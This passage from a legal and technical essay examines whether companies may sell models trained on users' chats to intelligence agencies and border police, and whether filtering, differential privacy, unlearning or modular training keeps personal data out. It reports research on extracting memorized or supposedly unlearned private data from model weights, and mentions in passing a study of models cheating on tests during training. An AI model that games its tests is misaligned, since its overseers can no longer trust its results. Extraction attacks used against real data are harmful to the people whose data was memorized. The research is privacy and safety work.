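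The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which adds to the UK GDPR a list of purposes that count as compatible with any original purpose, including protecting public security and detecting or preventing crime. A company whose new use is on the list does not have to weigh the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection or people's expectations. The rules are tighter if it first collected the data by consent. A separate list supplies a lawful basis for processing that is necessary for national security, defence or fighting crime, without requiring the company to balance its interests against the individual's. Ministers can add to both lists. They can also designate police forces to process data jointly with the intelligence services under the intelligence services' rules, which weakens the boundary between the police and intelligence regimes.

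All these provisions require the processing to be necessary for the security purpose. A request for one person's chats, or even for a set of records about a smuggling ring, can meet that condition. The condition is much harder to meet when a company delivers a general model, because most of the model's contents have nothing to do with any threat. A British company could argue that an agency needs a capable model and that capable models memorize some text. A regulator might accept this, but it would be hard to justify calling each memorized passage necessary. If the weights contain no personal data, the company does not need to rely on these provisions.

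### Intelligence services as buyers

Intelligence services already buy commercial data in bulk, often from brokers who collect it through apps and online advertising. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, reviewed the law in Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US and found that none has a coherent framework for such data from purchase to deletion. Since 2022, at least three Hungarian services have used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the country's intelligence service had no clear legal basis for buying metadata from companies. The defence ministry responded by applying the rules for openly available information. The Dutch oversight body criticised purchases in 2018 and 2024, and the government announced improvements in 2025.

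Interface also surveyed people who work in intelligence oversight in eleven democracies. All but one delegation said that nobody tells them about new contracts with data companies. None can block a contract, and none had audited the sharing of purchased data with other agencies. Oversight bodies that are not told when an agency buys location records are unlikely to be told when it buys a model, which most officials would regard as software.

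The agencies value such data partly for training. Interface quotes a review of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which found that the services are "using the structure and attributes of the whole dataset to build capability" and not looking for individual records. This is the broad claim in premise 2, and the reviewers had no reason to help the opponent. The finding also shows that the law is inconsistent. A British service that acquired millions of private chats to train its own model would hold a bulk personal dataset, for which the Act requires a warrant or another authorisation. If it bought a finished model trained on the same chats, it would get much the same capability and probably need neither.

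### The fresh-collection test and the model

Suppose the border police buy the model and it reproduces the sentence about the brother's hearing. Under the 2016 test, the police may use it only if the constitution would let the state obtain this information again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. Reading a private conversation on a company's servers is comparable to tapping a phone. Rating asylum seekers would not justify such an intrusion, and nothing in the sister's account points to a serious crime. If the model had instead reproduced a message about a planned bombing, the police could use it because they would have a serious enough purpose and a specific lead.

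The analogy is already strained, because the test assumes somebody knows what the data contain. When the company delivers the weights, neither side knows that the sentence is in them, so nobody can judge its importance or find a lead in it. A court could sensibly apply the test only when the sentence appears on an officer's screen. That would protect the brother from having the sentence used against him but give him no grounds to stop the delivery.

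The test gives no single answer for the improved grasp of German, because the result depends on how one describes what is to be collected again. If it is the training set, the police would fail, since no court would let them read millions of private conversations to teach a model German. If it is the skill, they would pass, since they could hire translators or commission texts. The second description fits the court's reasoning better, because the test exists to stop the state from evading the limits on intrusive surveillance, and knowledge of German idiom reveals nothing that those limits protect. But the first description shows why the transfer bothers people, as the police benefit from a collection that they would not have been allowed to carry out themselves.

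The 2023 ruling protects the brother more, because it restricts what the police may find out about him with any model, whatever its training data. A tool that rated every asylum seeker at the border would very probably be unconstitutional if there were no identifiable danger and the law did not tightly limit its data and methods.

He has no such protection against an American agency. The 2016 judgment limits what German authorities may share with foreign states, but those authorities share nothing when an American company sells its model to the NSA. His sister would have to bring any complaint against the company, under the GDPR.

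## US rules on agencies acquiring models trained on personal data

The United States has no general purpose-limitation rule. Premise 4, that no law permits the change of purpose, matters only where some law forbids the change, so an opponent of the transfer has to rely on narrower laws about government records, searches, intelligence work and broken promises to consumers.

Most of these laws protect Americans, so this section moves the example to the United States. Suppose a US citizen in Ohio tells a chatbot about her debts and about her brother, a dentist from Aleppo who has applied for asylum in the United States. The company trains on her chats and sells a variant of the model to an American intelligence agency.

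### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a purpose limitation rule. A federal agency that asks people for information must tell them why, and it may not disclose their records without written consent unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", meaning a disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency only has to describe the use in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and agencies have often published very broad descriptions.

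Courts have sometimes enforced the compatibility requirement. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had sent a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the navy's purpose in collecting the information and its purpose in disclosing it, and found too little convergence in this case.

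The Privacy Act binds federal agencies, not the companies that sell to them, so it doesn't restrict the chatbot company. It restricts the agency buying the model only if the model counts as a "system of records", from which an agency retrieves information by name or another identifier. A model may not qualify, because an analyst can type a name into a prompt but the weights contain no file under that name. Feldman notes that if a model did qualify, the agency would have to tell people whether it held a record about them, give them a copy and consider their corrections. He thinks this may be infeasible. The Act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it would protect the sister but not her brother.

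### Data that people give to companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that investigators need a warrant. The Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned dialled phone numbers. Under this doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave everything a person types into a chatbot without that protection.

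The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the government needs a warrant to get a week of a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been, because the records reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 in June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of it around the time of the crime. The data came from Location History, a service that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to switch the service on.

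The Court rejected both arguments. Google had repeatedly prompted users to enable the service without telling them how often it would record them or how the data might reach the government. In the majority's view, people do not share private information with a company "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Chats fit that description well. But the holding covers only location data, and *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that *Smith* and *Miller* remain good law. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, doubts the distinction between those cases and the newer ones, because telephones and banks were also indispensable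 in the 1970s.

*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) reduces the reasoning in *Chatrie* to two considerations: how sensitive the data are, and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to have and use them. The second is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the woman wants the company's system to read her message so that it can answer. If she left the training setting on, the government could add that she had agreed to a further use. Her best reply is that the same argument failed in *Chatrie*. People learn no more about intelligence agencies from a setting that invites them to help improve a model than they did from Google's prompts.

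An agency that demanded a user's chats would probably need a warrant. Buying a model trained on those chats involves no demand, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the government needs a warrant when it pays.

### What agencies can buy

US agencies maintain that *Carpenter* limits only compelled disclosure, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. They buy location records and browsing histories without a warrant. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data harvested from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

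Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* undermines this position, since it makes little sense for a person's rights to depend on whether the government paid. They do not expect the courts to settle this soon, because agencies keep their purchases secret and lawsuits take years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill concerned purchases of data, so it might not have covered a model trained on that data.

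The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, set rules for commercial data in May 2024. It later reissued them with few changes as a policy memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. Under these rules, purchased data are "sensitive" if an agency knows or reasonably expects them to contain a substantial volume of Americans' identifiable information, or more than a minimal volume of especially revealing information, such as finances, health or political opinions.

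Before obtaining sensitive data, the agency must establish its legal authority, assess the privacy risks and consider whether filtered or anonymised data would meet its need. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve. The agency must also decide whether the data need enhanced safeguards, such as limits on who may search them, and include the purchase in an annual report to ODNI. Just Security objects that each agency decides for itself what counts as a substantial volume.

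These rules arguably already cover models. They define commercially available information as any data or other information that companies customarily sell or license, and weights are literally data. If so, an agency would have to ask whether it reasonably expects the weights to contain more than a minimal volume of sensitive information about Americans. The extraction experiments make it hard to rule this out confidently, but the memorized share of any one model may well be minimal. ODNI's guidance on models mentions these rules when discussing fine-tuning and outputs, but not in its instructions on acquiring a model.

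### Broken promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include changing how a company uses people's data. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had rented customers' information to marketers after promising not to share it, and had rewritten its privacy policy to cover data it already held. In February 2024 the FTC warned that quietly amending terms to allow AI training on existing data could also be unfair or deceptive.

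The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum is the closest American precedent for the transfer. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under another brand. NBC News reported in 2019 that the company was also offering the technology to law enforcement and the military. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC acknowledged in its complaint that the business customers never received users' photos, but the settlement still required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos.

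The order supports the broad claim in premise 2, that a model carries something the company gained from the data. The FTC treated the software as a benefit the company should not keep, and it did not have to prove that anyone could recover a photo from the software.

The weakness in the Ohio woman's case is that the FTC would need to find a deceptive or unfair practice. None of the consumer terms examined earlier promised not to sell to governments. The closest is Anthropic's statement that it uses personal data in training "solely to make Claude better for everyone". The FTC would have to show that this wording was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. The company could cite the survey by Tran and colleagues, in which people's ratings hardly changed with who received the chats.

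An FTC deletion order would bind the company but not the agency, which could keep running its copy. The FTC has mostly obtained such orders through settlements, so courts have hardly tested its power to impose them. The FTC may be less inclined to seek them now, because the Trump administration told it in the 2025 AI Action Plan to review earlier cases that might burden AI development.

### Collection and the guidance on foundation models

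Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect, retain or disseminate information about "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. These procedures differ between agencies but generally apply once an agency has "collected" information, usually by receiving it. Information that an analyst views without saving or using it does not count as collected.

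This definition created a problem when agencies began to buy AI models. If a model contained its training data, buying it might count as collecting personal information about much of the American public. The U.S. Intelligence Community tried to settle the question in three steps in its *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (October 2024).

An agency acquires a model if it hosts the model or uses it on terms different from the public's. Acquiring a model does not, by itself, generally amount to collecting its training data. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the agency can access the data in their original form, directly or by reverse engineering, and whether it has the authorization and intent to do so. Agencies should also review the model's purpose and, as far as is practicable, its training data. They should not acquire a model if the remaining risks outweigh its value.

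**Modification and augmentation.** An agency modifies a model by changing its weights, for example through fine-tuning, and augments it by connecting it to other data or tools. If it does either with information it has collected about Americans, it must follow its Attorney General guidelines, including any applicable rules on searching, keeping and sharing the information. Before doing either with data obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it should coordinate with the Department of Justice and ODNI.

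Every prompt an analyst enters needs an authorized purpose, even in a public chatbot. If the model returns information that the agency does not appear to hold already, and the analyst copies, saves, supplements or uses it, the agency is presumed to have collected it. If the agency fine-tuned the model on a dataset, the rules for searching that dataset may also apply to prompts.

This guidance differs most sharply from European law in how it treats intent. The EDPB discounts a holder's lack of interest in identifying people, because motives change. Under the American guidance, an agency that has the technical means to extract some training data can still acquire a model without this counting as collection, so long as it has no authorization or plan to extract the data. The protection of a person's words in the training data therefore depends largely on the agency's own intentions until those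 words appear on somebody's screen.

It is unclear whether the guidance is still in force. Government lawyers were supposed to review it every six months, but Feldman (2026) found that no revision had been published. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". It did not name the interim guidance, which covers Executive Order 12333 but had a review schedule tied to the Biden memorandum. The new memorandum also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September.

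If the guidance has lapsed, agencies no longer have to meet its requirements, but they also cannot cite it as an official statement that buying a model is not collection. The executive order and the Attorney General guidelines still apply.

### Storing and learning

Feldman accepts the acquisition rule. Agencies usually receive a finished commercial model without its training data, so he thinks it sensible not to treat the purchase as if it were a delivery of documents. He rejects the rule on fine-tuning because it applies procedures written for databases to something that isn't one. He tests it on the Defense Department's guidelines, which produce strange results:

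- **Keeping data.** The department may generally keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If one document in a fine-tuning set reaches its deletion date, the agency might have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence without retraining.
- **Sharing data.** People may receive such information only if they need it and have the right training. Every user of the model might therefore have to qualify for access to all the documents behind it, even if it never reveals any of them.
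- **Searching data.** Searches must be narrow and have a written justification. Applied to a fine-tuned model, this could mean a justification for every prompt.

He argues that a cautious agency lawyer will conclude that not fine-tuning at all is safer. Agencies will then either depend on commercial models they can't inspect or adapt, or attach a model to a searchable database, which is easier to regulate but may perform less well.

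He first proposes a safe harbor for models that have been shown not to have memorized protected information, have withstood organized attempts to extract it, and filter personal details out of their answers. Agencies would face lighter duties for such models because "compliance should attach to what the user sees". As a later step, he would have the Attorney General guidelines distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

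The distinction is sound for most training text, and Feldman relies on safeguards to keep the risk of memorization low. But it supports the lenient acquisition rule he accepts better than it supports his objection to the strict fine-tuning rule. By the capacity estimates given earlier, fine-tuning on a small set of documents could leave a model about a thousand times as much capacity to memorize each token as pretraining does. Strict rules for fine-tuning and lenient ones for acquisition therefore match the risk of memorization fairly well.

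The safe harbor also has weaknesses. Failed extraction attempts cannot prove that a model has memorized nothing. Filtering a model's answers doesn't change its weights, so anyone who receives a copy without the filter also receives whatever the model memorized. This matters in practice because NSPM-11 orders agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models, whereas the interim guidance required separate consideration before they shared models trained on intelligence data. Feldman's proposal also leaves unclear who would check an agency's claim that its model qualifies. Just Security's objection to agencies classifying their own data purchases would apply equally here.

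Still, requiring evidence about memorization would improve on the current rules, which make an agency's duties depend largely on who trained the model. The same requirement could apply to models that agencies buy. An agency that holds the weights could test them for passages it already has, and it could require the company to test for the rest of the training data, including consumers' chats, before delivery.

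### Benefiting from data an agency could not gather

Feldman worries that the rules push agencies towards commercial models. Civil-liberties advocates have reason to worry instead that the acquisition rule lets agencies benefit from data they could not lawfully gather. A related complaint in Just Security is that brokers sell agencies location records that the agencies would need a warrant to demand. With a model, an agency can benefit from such records without even buying them.

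Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model that understands how Americans talk about money and family in private. Its obligations depend heavily on the route it takes:

| Route | Main requirement | What the agency receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demand people's chats from the company | Probably a warrant for each person or defined group | The chats |
| Buy a set of chats and train on them | Senior approval, a review of safeguards, and the Attorney General guidelines | The chats and a model |
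| Buy a model that the company trained on its users' chats | A review of the model's purpose and risks | A model, with whatever it has memorized |

The second route may be closed, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids many online services to voluntarily disclose the contents of customers' messages. It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. The act also prohibits only knowing disclosure, so a company that does not know which passages its model has memorized would have a good defence to a claim over disclosing the weights.

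Defenders of the rule can answer that the last route gives the agency the least. The agency receives a skill and perhaps a few fragments of the training data, and if an analyst keeps a fragment about an American, the Attorney General guidelines apply to it. The constitutional protection in *Chatrie* is against the government learning about people's private lives, and improving a model's English doesn't involve that. Treating the agency as having "collected" a commercial model's training data would also be unworkable, because the agency would have to apply its guidelines to much of the public web.

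This answer is convincing where the company trained the model for its own reasons before the agency bought it, but much weaker if the agency asked for the training. Courts apply the Fourth Amendment to private parties who search on the government's behalf, so a company that trained on particular users' chats at an agency's request might count as the government's agent. The interim guidance does not address that case. Under the guidance, agencies should look into the training data only where this is reasonable and practicable, and a company can make it impracticable by declining to answer. But an agency is a large customer and could refuse to buy unless the company clearly accounts for any private chats in the training data.

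### The woman in Ohio

If the agency hosts the variant on its own servers, it has acquired the model. Even if the model can reproduce her sentence about her brother's asylum hearing, the agency has probably not collected that sentence under the interim guidance, because it does not have her chats and does not intend to reconstruct them.

An analyst then asks the model about Syrian dentists, and the sentence appears in its answer. The agency has still collected nothing if the analyst only reads the sentence, but it presumably has if the analyst pastes it into a report, unless the agency already held the information. The presumption applies whether or not the sentence is true, so it would also cover a claim the model had invented. That protection is useful because neither the analyst nor the woman can easily tell a true claim from an invented one.

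Once the agency has collected the sentence, its duties depend on whom the sentence is about. The sister is a US person, so the agency must follow its guidelines on keeping and sharing information that identifies her. Her brother will not count as a US person until he becomes a permanent resident and the agency knows it. The analyst could therefore remove everything that identifies the sister and keep the hearing date in the brother's file, even though he is the one the date could harm.

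If the agency had also fine-tuned the model on intercepted messages, its rules for searching those messages might apply to the analyst's prompt. The sister would then be protected partly because the agency used other people's data, since the company's training on her own chats triggers no such rule.

The woman in Germany and her brother have less protection than either of them, because they are not US persons and the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad. A 2022 executive order gave Europeans some safeguards against American signals intelligence and a way to complain about it, but buying a commercial model is not signals intelligence. Premise 4 fails for them in the United States because the agency needs no permission.

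## Separating model variants by technical means

Premise 5 is that neither technical separation nor a contract with the agency solves the problem. Technical separation would be the stronger solution if it worked, because it changes what the agency receives instead of relying on the agency's restraint. For the woman in Germany, the test is whether separation keeps any of three things from the agency: her own words, the facts about her brother, and the model's slight improvement at handling conversations like hers.

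### What "separate" can mean

Separate hosting means that the company puts a copy of the model on servers that only the agency uses. The copy has the same weights as the consumer model, so it retains any personal data the consumer model memorized. Separate hosting keeps the agency's prompts away from other customers, but it may leave the people whose data was memorized worse off, because an agency with its own copy can make far more attempts to extract that data than a consumer can.

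With separate fine-tuning, the company or the agency trains a copy of the shared weights on specialised material. This keeps consumers' chats out of the agency's model only if the copy was made before the company trained on them, because further training on military manuals isn't aimed at removing what the model has already learned.

A company can also train a base model without consumer data, but it would have to decide what counts as consumer data. Leaving out chats is much easier than leaving out every forum post and review on the web.

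Finally, a developer can train the model so that each source of data mainly changes its own part of the model, and then, in the agency's copy, delete the part that learned from chats. Switching that part off is not enough, because anyone who holds the weights could switch it on again.

The table assumes that nobody has posted the woman's conversation publicly.

| Kind of separation | Her words | Facts about her brother | Skill gained from chats |
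|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hosting | Reach the agency | Reach the agency | Reaches the agency |
| Fine-tuning the finished consumer model | Mostly still there, perhaps harder to extract | The same | Reaches the agency |
| Fine-tuning a copy saved before the chats | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Base model without consumer data | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, though other text teaches much of it |
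| Deleting the part that learned from chats | Stopped if the chats changed nothing else | The same | Mostly stopped |

When companies advertise separation, they usually mean separate hosting and a promise not to train on the customer's inputs. This protects the government's data but not consumers' data, and even the protection for the government can have a gap. When a user of Anthropic's commercial products rates a reply, the company receives the whole conversation. It may keep the conversation for up to five years and use it for training after removing the link to the user and customer. Administrators of its Team and Enterprise plans can turn the rating button off.

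### Filtering before training

The most dependable way to keep data out of a model is not to train on it. Chats are easier to leave out than most material because they come from the company's own logs, so it knows the source of each one. Filtering by content is much harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A filter for personal information in web text would face the same trade-off between catching its targets and keeping harmless text, since a name and a date might belong to an asylum seeker or a footballer.

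Missing some of the unwanted data can also weaken filtering. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep small models from learning Spanish while training them on English and Spanish children's stories. Filtering became much less effective once a few unlabelled Spanish stories got through. A company that filtered out its chat logs but scraped a forum where users paste their chats might have a similar problem.

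Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same text, reduces memorization, takes little compute and does little harm to a model's abilities. If a woman states the same fact about her brother in twenty different ways, deduplication can't recognise the repetition, so it protects her exact wording better than it protects her brother's privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows a company to train on the chats but limits how much any one record can affect the result. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

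Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Including a record can raise the probability of any given finding from the model by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit applies to the weights themselves, so it covers everything an agency later does with them, including any number of attempts to extract training data.

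Developers usually achieve this by changing two things in ordinary training. For each record i in a batch, they calculate the change to the weights that the record calls for, gᵢ, and shrink it if it is larger than a fixed size C. They then add random noise to the total before averaging over the B records in the batch:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

update = (1/B) · (Σ ĝᵢ + noise of size σC)

The largest published example is Google's VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), σ was about 0.61, so the noise in each step was about 61% as large as the most that one record could contribute. B was about 518,000, and a typical record entered only about four of the 100,000 steps. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion.

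Suppose an agency wants the date of the brother's asylum hearing, and a model trained without the date would produce it one time in a thousand. At ε = 2, the factor e² is about 7.4, so if the date appeared in a single training sequence, the agency's chance rises to at most 0.74%. The protection weakens quickly when several sequences contain the date. By the simplest rule, a guarantee of ε for one sequence becomes kε for k sequences.

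| Sequences containing the date | Combined ε | Highest possible chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No limit |

These are upper bounds, and Chua and colleagues note that tighter ones exist for this kind of training. The actual chance might be far lower. But if the woman asked for ten revisions of her brother's statement, the transcript could easily fill four sequences, and the simple rule would then give her no guarantee.

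The remedy is to protect each user instead of each record, so that D and D′ differ by everything one person wrote. Chua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails, treating each sender as a user. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On book summaries, where they protected each book as a unit, it rose only from 25.6 without differential privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1. Personal messages probably resemble the emails more than the book summaries.

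Protection for each user is still rare in chatbot research. *Urania* (2025), a system for summarising how people use AI, protects individual conversations, and its developers call protecting users an open problem. The brother needs broader protection still because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, several people's messages may contain the same secret. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists related records of this kind among the reasons that differential privacy fits text poorly.

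*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), acknowledges that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences, though it essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one. The announcement adds that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better when data can be matched to users, as a company can do with its chats.

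Training with this kind of privacy takes a lot of computation and memory. According to the figures in its technical report, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as an ordinary model with eight times as many weights might use. Sinha and McKenna recommend training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual, and *FlashDP* (2025) describes the extra memory needed to handle each record's contribution separately. The trained model is also less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 39.1 against 61.0. Google puts VaultGemma about level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

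VaultGemma's technical report found no memorization in a test of about a million samples of training text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that random samples would mostly contain text that nobody could expect a model to memorize. They tried about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Two comparable models trained without differential privacy completed about 11%. This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text. But a model can memorize a good deal of text even when its developer honestly reports "no detectable memorization". Diwan and colleagues also got details of real people from 2 of 200 simple prompts, though they couldn't check whether those details came from the training data.

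Even perfect differential privacy would leave intact the model's skill at understanding German debt letters, because it suppresses what is peculiar to one record and keeps what many records share. It is therefore a good answer to the narrow claim in premise 2, but it does not answer the broad one.

### Unlearning

A company that has already trained on the chats can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining without the data achieves this for the records themselves, but is often prohibitively expensive for today's models, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, 2024). The paper also distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, two aims that people often confuse.

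*K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning, divides the less compute-intensive methods along similar lines. Some change the weights, for example by running training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model predicts it worse. Others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model answers, perhaps by altering the question or editing the output. Like an output filter, such an intervention is no use to the woman if the agency holds the weights.

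Changing a model's weights often hides information without removing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, trained a model on their postcodes, insurance numbers and other details, and then made it unlearn some of them. Asked directly for a postcode, the model produced nonsense, so an auditor who could only ask it questions would have passed it. The researchers then restricted the model to letters and digits and chose the *least* likely one at each step. This recovered up to 97% of the postcodes after one common unlearning method, which trained the model in reverse and so pushed the right answers to the bottom of its ranking.

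Further training can also restore information that a company has made a model unlearn. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn a set of independent facts, so that knowing some would not help in guessing the rest. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Its accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original level. Unlearning had left the information in the model, and retraining on the other facts made it accessible again.

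A border police force resembles the attacker in Deeb and Roger's unlearning study, who knows some of the removed facts and trains the model on them to recover the rest. Suppose the company had used one procedure to unlearn the asylum claims that 1,000 people made in chats, and the police already had files on 800 of them. Training the model on those 800 files might bring back many of the other 200 claims. The police might even do this by accident, since agencies fine-tune models on their own documents. Deeb and Roger tested facts about history and science, so applying their result to facts about people is an extrapolation. They also found signs that information from a later training stage is easier to remove than information from pretraining, which would help if the company added the chats late in training.

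Newer methods resist retraining better but do not solve the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that targets parts of the model's internal representations where changes are harder to reverse, and reports substantially better resistance. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method and its closest rival both became less effective after a single pass of retraining on the removed data. Some recovery is unavoidable in that test, because the retraining teaches the data again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a fairer test, which gives the same retraining to a model that never had the data and compares how fast the two models improve.

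### Models with removable parts

Because removing data after training is difficult, a developer can plan for removal before training starts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model from "experts", blocks of weights, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. They trained a base model on a trillion tokens of public web text and froze it. They then trained a separate expert on each of seven other sources, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, for 50 billion tokens each. Since everything else was frozen, the Reddit posts could change only the Reddit expert and the settings that decide when the model uses it. Deleting both leaves a model that was not trained on those posts.

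The loss in quality was moderate. On 31 tasks, the full model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public base alone. A smaller version with four sources scored 47.8. An ordinary model of the same design, trained on all the sources together, scored 46.3 with equal compute and 51.5 with twice as much. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model wrote worse news stories but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

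An expert that stays in the model can still leak its training data. With the mathematics expert included, the researchers extracted 0.7% of the documents they tried, compared with 0.1% from a model never trained on them. A company could combine removable experts with differential privacy, which the researchers recommend for training experts on sensitive data.

Gradient routing reaches a similar result within one training run. The developer reserves some of the weights for a labelled category of data. Records from that category update only those weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. It slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, about as many as for a model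 that had never trained on biology, compared with 13 million to undo a leading unlearning method.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One run produced the equivalent of five separately filtered models for a fifth of the compute. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, a filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the modular method. Unlabelled records tended to update the module that had already specialised in their subject, which could help with chats that reach the training set by an unexpected route.

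However, this design may not fully protect the woman. In the main experiment, half the batches from a restricted subject also updated the shared weights, because this improved the model. Deleting a module therefore removed most of the ability but may have left some records behind. Roland and colleagues measured lost ability, which was their concern. A company that wanted to protect chats would have to block those updates and accept a somewhat weaker model.

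Developers often train on users' chats after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know how that later training would affect their modules. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added removable parts to pretrained base models with up to 32 billion weights and confined cheating on tests, an unwanted behavior, to one of those parts. Nobody appears to have tried the same with users' chats. Commercial models are also much larger than the models in either study.

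Roland and colleagues want to let trusted customers use dangerous knowledge that the public version lacks. An agency is an obvious trusted customer, so a company with a modular model may have more commercial reason to add a cybersecurity module to the agency's copy than to remove one trained on chats.

### Proving what went into a model

If a company says it built its government variant without consumer chats, nobody can confirm this by examining the weights. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much can be learned from the weights. They repeated one stage of training for the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They then used membership inference to try to tell the inserted documents from the ones left out. Methods that examined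 only the finished model scored within 0.07 of guessing. Comparing the finished model with a near-identical one trained without the documents worked much better, but the results for any single document still varied too much to be reliable.

Neither the woman nor the company can therefore use the weights to prove whether the company used her conversation, so the evidence has to come from records made during training. Khlaaf and colleagues want policy on military AI to focus on where data came from rather than on the amount of computing power or the release of weights. OLMo 2 is an example of full disclosure because its developers published the data sources for every stage, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sets out. No company will publish its users' chats, but it could show its records to an auditor in confidence.

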